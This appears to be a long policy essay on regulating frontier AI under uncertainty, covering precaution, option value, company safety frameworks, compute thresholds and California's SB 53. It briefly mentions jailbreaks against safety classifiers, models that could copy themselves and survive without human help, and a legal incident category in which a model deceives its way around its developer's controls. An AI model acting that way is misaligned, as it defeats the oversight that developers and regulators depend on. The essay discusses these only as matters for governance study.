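The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the objection that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option. Suppose a regulator bans a model because it might help someone design a pathogen. The ban might also prevent the discovery of a treatment, and the regulator can't prove that it won't, so the ban fails the same test as the model. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly object in *Radical Optionality* that the strong form ignores the harm regulation can do. They argue, for example, that barriers to building nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution from other fuels.

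Defenders of precaution can reply by narrowing the principle. It would apply only to catastrophic and irreversible harms, and a precaution would be acceptable only if it did not itself threaten a harm of that kind. Delaying a model for six months may cost money and perhaps lead to deaths, but as long as the delay doesn't risk a catastrophe, the principle no longer rules out both delaying the model and releasing it.

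Winter and Bullock doubt that even this narrower version applies to AI. They argue that if democracies held back, research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their argument is reasonable against a long national ban on frontier development, but much weaker against a requirement to spend a few weeks testing a model, because a delay that short is unlikely to decide whether a pandemic happens.

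Two legal texts show how precaution can work in practice, and both tie it to research. The first is the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which limits the trade restrictions countries may impose to protect food safety and the health of animals and plants. A country must normally base such a restriction on a scientific risk assessment, but Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally on the information available when the scientific evidence is insufficient. It must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

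Japan lost a WTO case over these duties in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, it had required exporters to test their pest treatment separately on each variety of a fruit to show that it worked. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Article 5.7 did not protect this requirement, because Japan had neither sought the information it needed nor reviewed the measure within a reasonable time.

The European Commission's 2000 Communication on the precautionary principle extends the idea beyond trade. Authorities should make a precautionary measure proportionate to the level of protection they want, examine the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measure as new data come in. They may also decide who must produce the missing evidence, so they can make the company that wants to sell a product pay for the research. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose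 AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, invokes this cost-benefit version of the principle.

The duty to do research also helps expose bad faith. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence and governments can misuse precaution for demagogy or protectionism. A government that wants only to shelter its own growers has little reason to fund a study that might remove the justification for its ban. A similar AI rule would limit a capability provisionally, name the body that must study it and set a date for review. But a review date guarantees little if the body has no access to the models, or if firms that have already paid to comply prefer to keep the rule as a barrier to newcomers.

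### What a government gains by waiting

Economists have studied a more exact version of the question since the 1970s. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry analysed choices such as whether to build on a wilderness. Nobody can restore the land once it is built on, but an owner who leaves it alone can still build later. If people will know more by then about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits.

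Let v be the unknown net value of going ahead later. An owner who must decide without learning more can expect max(0, E[v]), where E is the expected value, because going ahead makes sense only if v is positive on average. An owner who will learn v before deciding can expect E[max(0, v)]. This is never smaller, because the owner can decline whenever v is negative, and the difference is the value of the information. Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". As the OECD explains, waiting has this value only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and the owner can learn more in the meantime.

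People usually cite this theory as a reason to delay a technology, but the OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. Firms may buy equipment to comply with a rule and find no other use for it. Winter and Bullock add that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. The theory can therefore support delaying either a rule or a release, depending on which would be harder to undo.

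The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Laboratory tests of an unreleased AI model nearly fit this assumption. But some harms appear only when millions of people use a system, and a government that delays the system's release will learn little about them.

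It seems natural that the prospect of better science should always justify more caution today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show that it doesn't. They study a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage is. Someone who expects to know more soon has a reason to postpone prevention as well, since they will be able to aim it better. Gollier and colleagues find that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if "prudence" is more than twice "risk aversion". For a person who gets utility u(c) from consumption c, these are

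prudence P = −u‴/u″, and risk aversion A = −u″/u′.

Risk aversion (A) measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence (P) measures how much they save because the future is uncertain. In a formula that economists often use for utility (u), both depend on consumption (c) and a single number, γ. A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so P exceeds 2A only when γ is below 1. Many economists think γ is 1 or higher, in which case the prospect of learning more would not by itself call for earlier prevention. Irreversibility can still favour caution, but a government has to show that it is present.

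Gollier and Treich (2003) identify conditions under which precaution is economically efficient and explain why a competitive economy is still unlikely to produce it. One likely reason is that a firm that delays its product bears the whole cost of the delay, while its rivals and the public also benefit from what it learns.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI in 2024. In their model, a new technology makes every sector that adopts it more productive, but it may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors may then be unable to go back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, speeding up as confidence grows. If the damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when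 technical progress is faster. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

Other models lead to different recommendations. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, contrasts Acemoglu and Lensman's result with one by Joshua Gans, in which people learn about a technology by adopting it and faster adoption is generally better. The results differ largely because of Hanemann's distinction, and both of its cases occur with real AI systems. Testers can study whether a model knows how to make a pathogen before anyone uses it, but its effect on lonely teenagers may become apparent only after they have used it.

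### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see when delay is worthwhile. Suppose that releasing an AI system yields benefits of 10 in the first year and 90 over all later years. There is a 0.1 probability that the system is hazardous, in which case releasing it causes harm of 600. A regulator who wants the highest expected value for society can release the system now or wait a year.

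| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 90 − 0.1 × 600 | 40 |
| Wait a year without research | 90 − 0.1 × 600 | 30 |
| Wait a year with research that finds half of hazards | 30 + 51 × 0.5 | 55.5 |
| Wait a year with research that finds every hazard | 30 + 51 × 1 | 81 |
| Release now, watch, and withdraw the system after a year if it is hazardous | 10 + 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 60 | 85 |

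Waiting without research is the worst choice in the table, because society loses the first year's benefits and then takes the same risk a year later.

Now suppose that research during the year would detect a hazardous system with probability d and never raise a false alarm. The regulator blocks the system if the researchers find a hazard. Blocking a hazardous system avoids a loss of 600 but gives up the later benefits of 90, a net gain of 510. The chance that the system is hazardous and the researchers notice is 0.1 × d, so research raises the value of waiting from 30 to 30 + 51d. This exceeds the 40 from releasing now only if d is greater than 10/51, or about 0.2.

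The answer depends heavily on the probability of a hazard. If that probability is p and researchers find a share d of hazards, research adds 510 × p × d, which must make up for the 10 lost by delaying a year. At p = 0.05, researchers must find about 39% of hazards. At p = 0.01, even perfect research adds only 5.1, too little to justify the delay. Two people may therefore agree on the benefits, the possible damage and the quality of the tests, and still disagree about delay because one thinks the hazard five times as likely.

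In the last row of the table, the regulator can undo the release. The system goes on sale at once and the regulator monitors it. If it proves hazardous, the developer withdraws it after a year, when it has done harm of 60 instead of 600. Monitored release is worth 85, more than waiting a year for perfect research. Delay needs research to justify it, and a reliable way to reverse a release can make delay unnecessary.

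That last result holds only if reversal works well. Waiting for perfect research would be better if the harm in the first year were above 100, or if withdrawal were too likely to fail. Let q be the probability that the regulator both notices a hazard and gets the system withdrawn in time. Release under watch is then worth 40 + 45q. This is better than waiting for perfect research only if q exceeds about 0.91, but better than waiting for research that finds half of hazards if q exceeds about 0.34.

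A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, though Bengio and colleagues warn that fixing problems after deployment disrupts users and that current methods for fixing them have limited effect. If the company has published the weights, the chance of undoing the release is close to zero, so monitoring the model afterward adds little. This is a good reason to require more testing before release for open-weight models than for models a company can withdraw.

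The example leaves out several practical considerations. Researchers do raise false alarms, and if they wrongly flag a share f of safe systems, waiting loses another 81f. A test that finds half of hazards and flags a fifth of safe systems then no longer justifies the delay. Research also costs money, and some of it could take place before the system is ready, without causing delay. A government may also reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which would favour waiting whenever research is at all informative.

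Rival developers weaken the case for delay. If another company releases an equally hazardous system during the year, the public suffers most of the harm anyway, and the company that waited loses the benefits of releasing. A rule binding every developer in a country solves this problem only among developers in that country. Competition also explains why the decision can't be left to the developer. A company that bears none of the 600 in harm gains 100 by releasing now and 90 by releasing later, so it releases now however good the research would be.

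Gan models a similar choice in much more detail, with an AI company dividing its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Part of the danger grows with every month that a capable model is in use, so slowing down gives researchers more time but also lengthens the exposure. In one scenario, going at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers that chance to 51% without delaying any capability. The best of the tested plans that also slowed capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, and slowing down becomes more attractive in Gan's model when customers can spare more computing power. But the result fits the simple example, since most of the gain comes from what researchers learn through the extra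 safety work.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), propose that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on developing the ability to make good ones. They assume that AI could bring changes as large as those of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what its risks will be, that it will need some government oversight, and that the capacity for such oversight takes years to build. In the worked example's terms, they want governments to raise d and q before they have to choose.

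Most of their measures concern information and staff. Developers would report sensitive safety information to the government and publish the rest, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would hire more experts, set security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, and do more testing. In the United States, this would mean giving a firm legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models.

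They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock argue that such measures hardly slow innovation. They estimate that a reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped, would have had about five companies each email the government every few months. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announces the essay, accepts that some other safety measures impose real costs. Winter and Bullock's claim therefore covers only selected policies. It is convincing for reporting and hiring, but less certain for the compulsory audits they would add later.

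The proposal is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend. They say governments should devote almost unlimited money and effort to it, since even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost when the stakes are this high. This resembles the catastrophic argument for precaution, which they are sceptical of when others use it to restrict AI. Any agency with a plausible story could claim a 5% chance of helping, and experts are scarcer than money.

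Others object that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon. Bullock (2026) compares this to giving an agency a hammer and hoping it doesn't imagine nails, and admits he can't rule it out. His essay relies on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. A reader who replied doubted that this would work in the United States, where the Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An agency whose leaders can lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding will struggle to build an expert staff that outsiders trust.

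Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because such powers could be abused. This makes their proposal safer but less complete. A well-informed government without the legal authority to stop a dangerous release would still have to pass a law first, and they report that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Flexible agency rules would shorten the process, but only if the legislature had already delegated the power.

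The approach also suits AI companies, which would face few new limits for now. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented it in *Import AI 456* (2026) as "a third way" between regulating and not regulating. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, an interview with Bullock, raises both the approach's convenience for companies and the question of political will. Companies' approval may help the measures pass, but companies have a reason to support the preparation and then oppose every proposal to act on it.

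Winter and Bullock would have governments impose substantive rules if it becomes clear that a risk is intolerable. The most serious gap in their proposal is that they do not say how much evidence would make this clear. Better information would narrow the disagreement, but the people who fought over SB 1047 could still read the same test results and disagree about whether it was time to impose such rules.

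## How does a finding about a future hazard become a rule?

An if-then commitment can limit such disputes by settling the response before the test results arrive. It ties specific safeguards to a specific capability. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that a developer whose safeguards aren't ready must hold the model back. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both accept such a commitment, because the sceptics expect to do little more than run the tests.

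Before a finding can become a rule, someone has to propose the hazard, trace the path by which AI would contribute to it, build a test for a capability on that path, set a risk threshold and choose the safeguards. A company or legislature then has to adopt the result. AI help with biological weapons has gone through all these steps, from a classroom exercise in 2023 to a state law in force since January 2026.

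### Proposing a hazard

Researchers in universities and AI companies are usually the first to describe a possible hazard, often with little evidence. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT described an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them an outline. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine for the same hour, so it couldn't show that the chatbots had added anything. That July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might be able to fill in the missing steps of weapons production within two to three years.

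Companies then decide which proposals to pursue, and they prefer hazards they can measure. OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these criteria restrict the company to dangers somebody has already identified.

A company can also drop a hazard, and legislators and officials can then require the company to assess it again. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking manipulation in its safety framework and said it would handle the problem through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns, as Fortune (2025) reported. Thirteen months later "harmful manipulation" was one of four risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law and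 the EU code of practice. The EU code requires companies to assess that risk.

### Tracing the path to harm

A threat model is a written account of how AI would contribute to a harm. According to Karnofsky, a threat model for biological weapons has to specify which parts of the work AI could help with, for which weapons and which people, and by how much. The usual account is that many more people might want such a weapon than know how to make one, and that a capable model could stand in for the expert adviser they lack.

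Arithmetic explains why researchers look for the hardest step. If a project has n steps and a novice completes step i with probability p_i, having completed those before it, the chance of finishing is

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n.

If a novice must complete three steps, with invented success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the overall chance of success is about 4%. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 4.5%, while one that raises the last step's probability to 0.5 raises it to about 40%. A threat model that identifies the wrong step as the obstacle will therefore lead evaluators to test for help that barely changes the novice's chance of success.

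The Carnegie primer suggests a way to test a threat model before any dangerous AI exists. Researchers let one group of novices message a human expert while another group works without one. If even the expert makes little difference, lack of advice is not the obstacle and the threat model is wrong. If the expert does help, the novices' questions are good material for later tests of AI. In 2024, Karnofsky knew of similar experiments, but their details were not public.

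### Testing whether models help novices

Nobody can run the definitive test, which would ask novices to make and release a weapon, so government institutes, company teams and contractors use substitutes that are less realistic but safer and faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common design in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with or without a model. Laboratory work on a harmless stand-in comes closest to the real task, but it is slow and expensive. Writing a plan is cheaper, and putting questions to the model alone is cheaper still.

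Two early studies found that language models gave little help in planning an attack. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan an imaginary attack, some using language models and some only the internet. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 the same year. Later models helped more. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of tasks in a laboratory.

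| Study | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams playing attackers | Written plan | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 for students, out of 10; neither significant |
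| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Written plan | Average score 63%, against 25% |
| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | Written laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a workable protocol |
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |

The 2025 studies of written work found large effects, but the laboratory study did not. One likely explanation is that advice only partly makes up for a lack of hands-on skill. But the percentages in the laboratory trial represent four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed. Anthropic's groups were also small, and each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

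Question sets have a different weakness: they can rule out danger but can't confirm it. Answering questions about biology is easier than making a weapon, so a company can clear a model that does badly, but a model that does well may or may not be dangerous. Companies could therefore clear models quickly while scores were low, but had no quick way to do so once scores rose.

Testers can also underestimate the model's ability if they use weak prompts or withhold tools that a determined user would have, and overestimate it if the model has memorised similar problems from its training data.

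### Setting the threshold and choosing the safeguards

So far the companies have written most of the thresholds themselves. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide whether a model has crossed one also work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Careful readers could disagree about what "significantly" means, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer settle such questions when they approve the company's risk reports. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs.

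Companies also have to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. A test estimates how much help a model gives, within a margin of error. A company can act as soon as the upper end of that range reaches the threshold, while it is still in doubt, or wait for the lower end to reach it as proof. Some companies leave a further buffer and act when a model comes near the threshold.

In 2025 the leading companies acted without proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic switched on its stronger ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for them, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning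 level for this kind of help. Amodei's forecast of two to three years roughly matched when companies could no longer rule out the danger, but he had made a stronger claim to the Senate.

ASL-3 includes classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. Biologists with a legitimate need can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. It protects the model's weights against theft as well.

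No company can prove that its classifiers will continue to work, because attackers keep adapting. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological classifiers from April to September 2026. The company had aimed for a method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined, and in October it declared the goal met. This is encouraging, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

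Safeguards can also be expensive enough to tempt a company to skip them. OpenAI's newest monitoring, which it introduced after a cyber incident, uses about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### How companies have rewritten their thresholds

Karnofsky thinks critics should complain less about vague early frameworks than about slow revision. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, and in December it still listed the July 2026 version as current. Some revisions reflect experience. For example, the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to as much as six after finding that staff were repeating tests when they could have been improving them.

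Other changes reduced what the company had promised. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model able to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, having concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for those safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it switched on ASL-3, it removed the requirement to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that, under its threat model, the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak would allow more easily than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but when a company changes a requirement the week before it must meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

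Anthropic has also rewritten its higher biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. The March 2025 version covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026 it has covered models that let a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording includes groups smaller than a state, but it requires the model to replace an expert rather than only help, so it is hard to say which version is stricter. Anthropic now measures against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which makes the threshold firmer because a company can't argue that its model adds little when rivals already sell something as dangerous.

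The largest change came in February 2026. Until then Anthropic had committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. The two differ little on help with known biological weapons, because the company promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or something better. For new kinds of weapon, it thinks developers would probably need security near the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale, but it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research group that studies AI governance, judges that admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise the company would break. The drawback is that a regulator can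 no longer treat the policy as an if-then commitment in the cases where acting alone would hurt Anthropic most.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because the pause is voluntary, he can also end it.

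OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk was "medium" or lower. Since April 2025 the company has been willing to release models with "high" capability once safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. This loosened the rule less than Fortune suggested, because the original risk score already took safeguards into account. Fortune also reported a clearer concession, that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model of "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. By August 2026 OpenAI had decided that the framework no longer fitted its systems and was rewriting it. In September its Astra model became the first it rated critical, for its cyber abilities.

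Google DeepMind's framework became more detailed in one respect. The 2024 version named dangerous capability levels but did not specify which safeguards each required. In February 2025 the company recommended a level of security for each, and that September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. For misuse, its staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and senior managers decide whether the argument is good enough.

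Anthropic has moved in the same direction, replacing predetermined tests and fixed lists of safeguards with arguments that a model is safe. Arguments are easier to update when new evidence appears, but they also make it harder to show that a company has broken its commitments, because there is no longer a set test result or list of safeguards to check against.

### From company policy to law

Eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting frameworks, and GovAI reports that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Legislators adopted some of the substance as well as the form. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident can qualify if the model gives expert-level assistance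 in creating or releasing a biological weapon. This closely resembles the path in the Carnegie primer, where the model replaces the expert adviser.

The companies' definitions of catastrophic risk differ from the legal ones. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses SB 53's lower thresholds in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also keeps its internal framework separate from the one it wrote for regulators. Anyone who wants to know what a company has bound itself to do has to read both documents and work out which one a court could enforce.

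Karnofsky suggests that legislators require companies to have risk policies with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. This avoids writing immature science into statute. But if the law holds a company to a policy the company wrote, the company can change its legal duty by rewriting a threshold. A legislature can prevent this by setting the threshold itself, but then it has to find a measure that will last.

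### Why laws count computing power

The measure that legislators have chosen most often is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For the first and usually largest stage of training, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on about 33 trillion tokens needs roughly 10^26 operations.

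Compute has several advantages as a legal test. A developer can calculate it before training begins, which gives a regulator time to prepare, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on evaluations. It costs so much that a threshold exempts universities and small firms, and in the past models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California sets the line for a frontier model at 10^26, including later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 order also used 10^26 for reporting, but set a line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, in recognition that the same amount of computing is not equally dangerous in every field.

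*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since given the strongest evidence against the proxy. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

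If better algorithms make training g times more efficient each year, a model that once took C operations to train takes C / g^t after t years. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly improvement as an illustration. At that rate, two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore covers a smaller share of dangerous models every year unless somebody lowers it.

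In California, a model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model however capable it is, so its developer doesn't have to publish a report before releasing it. Anthropic itself is still covered if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, which someone replying to backslashN thought likely. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers any of these models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and a developer above it can argue that its model is harmless. This makes the EU's rule more robust, because other evidence can override the compute threshold.

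backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion for international agreements, since inspectors who monitor only the largest computing clusters could miss a dangerous model. That worry is sound if the trend continues, though compute would still tell a government which companies to question first.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measure closer to capability: pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but thinks loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with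 the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized writers on the ethics of nanotechnology for treating the consequences of a possibility, such as people one day enhancing their brains with implants, as though they already demanded a response. This dropped the "if" and made a speculative future seem inevitable. Nordmann thought the reasoning was illogical and distracted from present problems.

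An if-then commitment is a fairly good answer to Nordmann, because it doesn't treat the condition as already met. Nobody has to believe that a model will ever help a novice make a weapon, and the commitment requires only testing until a test gives cause for concern. But the events of 2025 fit his description in one respect. Companies moved from "if the model has this capability" to "then we need safeguards" without establishing that the model had it. The step was defensible, since the safeguards were a small burden compared with the possible harm and the companies said openly that they were acting because they were unsure. A legislature would need a stronger reason to ban a model. Tests also measure only whether a model helps someone with a task, not how many people would attempt an attack or whether they would fail for some other reason.

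Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that anticipatory policy has to rest on assumptions, which tend to serve particular interests, so policymakers should label these assumptions and ask what happens if they are wrong. For example, a government that expects steady progress in AI should work out the downsides of its policy if progress stalled. Capability thresholds handle that case well, because no model would reach them. They do less to address whose interests the assumptions serve, since the companies have chosen most of the hazards, written the thresholds and judged the results. Chatham House proposes that an independent body assess some systems before anyone builds them, and ask whether an alternative without AI could do the same job with less risk.

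Anthropic's 2026 rewrite rests on an assumption of this kind. The company argues that it can't promise to pause alone, because the world might become less safe if it paused while less careful rivals went ahead. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It has thus loosened a safeguard because of a speculative condition, without a test of whether that condition holds. For models able to automate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Development can therefore continue when the company is unsure about its competitors, even though doubt about a model's biological abilities leads to more protection. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments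 are good enough.

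## Can rules for today's systems supply the missing evidence?

A law can require AI companies to describe their safety tests and report accidents. Researchers and legislators can then use this information to judge which hazards are real. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law are all based on this idea, though only California's was in force by December 2026.

### "Trust but verify"

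After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of AI researchers to advise California on what to do next. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach. The state trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise and most of the data. But the companies also have reasons to make those practices look good, so they must disclose the evidence and let others check it. The group drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulation as well as experiments, so a government that follows its example doesn't have to wait for a disaster to get evidence.

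According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the working group wanted companies to disclose their risks and safeguards, cybersecurity, pre-release tests, the effects of their models once in use and the sources of their training data. The group also called third-party risk assessments essential.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced the new disclosure duties in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* on 9 July 2025, weeks after the report came out, and credited the group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law adopted much of the group's advice on transparency but less of its advice on outside checks, and most of the law's later difficulties come from the advice it left out.

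### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its compute threshold. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a large developer must publish a framework stating its capability thresholds, its safeguards and who inside the company is responsible for them. It must review the framework every year and publish any change within 30 days. This creates a dated record of every threshold a company has loosened or tightened, which researchers can compare with what its models could do at the time.

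Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes these reports somewhat more credible than a voluntary blog post. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

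Some risks arise before a model goes on sale, when the developer's own staff use it. California's *SB 53* therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law keeps these summaries confidential.

Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

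- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to OES, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Members of the public can also report incidents, so if an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company can report it without relying on the agent's developer to do so.

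The law protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a dangerous behaviour must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

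By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the legal definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a definition can be so broad that it burdens fairly harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones. The department must consider how easily a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and how easily outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour definitions based on compute and revenue over those based on capability. The legislature still has to pass any change. The yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the first definition the governor wanted to change.

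### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature first passed a law rather different from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amended version, which follows California's law closely. Illinois joined them in July with a law that also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. It is the first state to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

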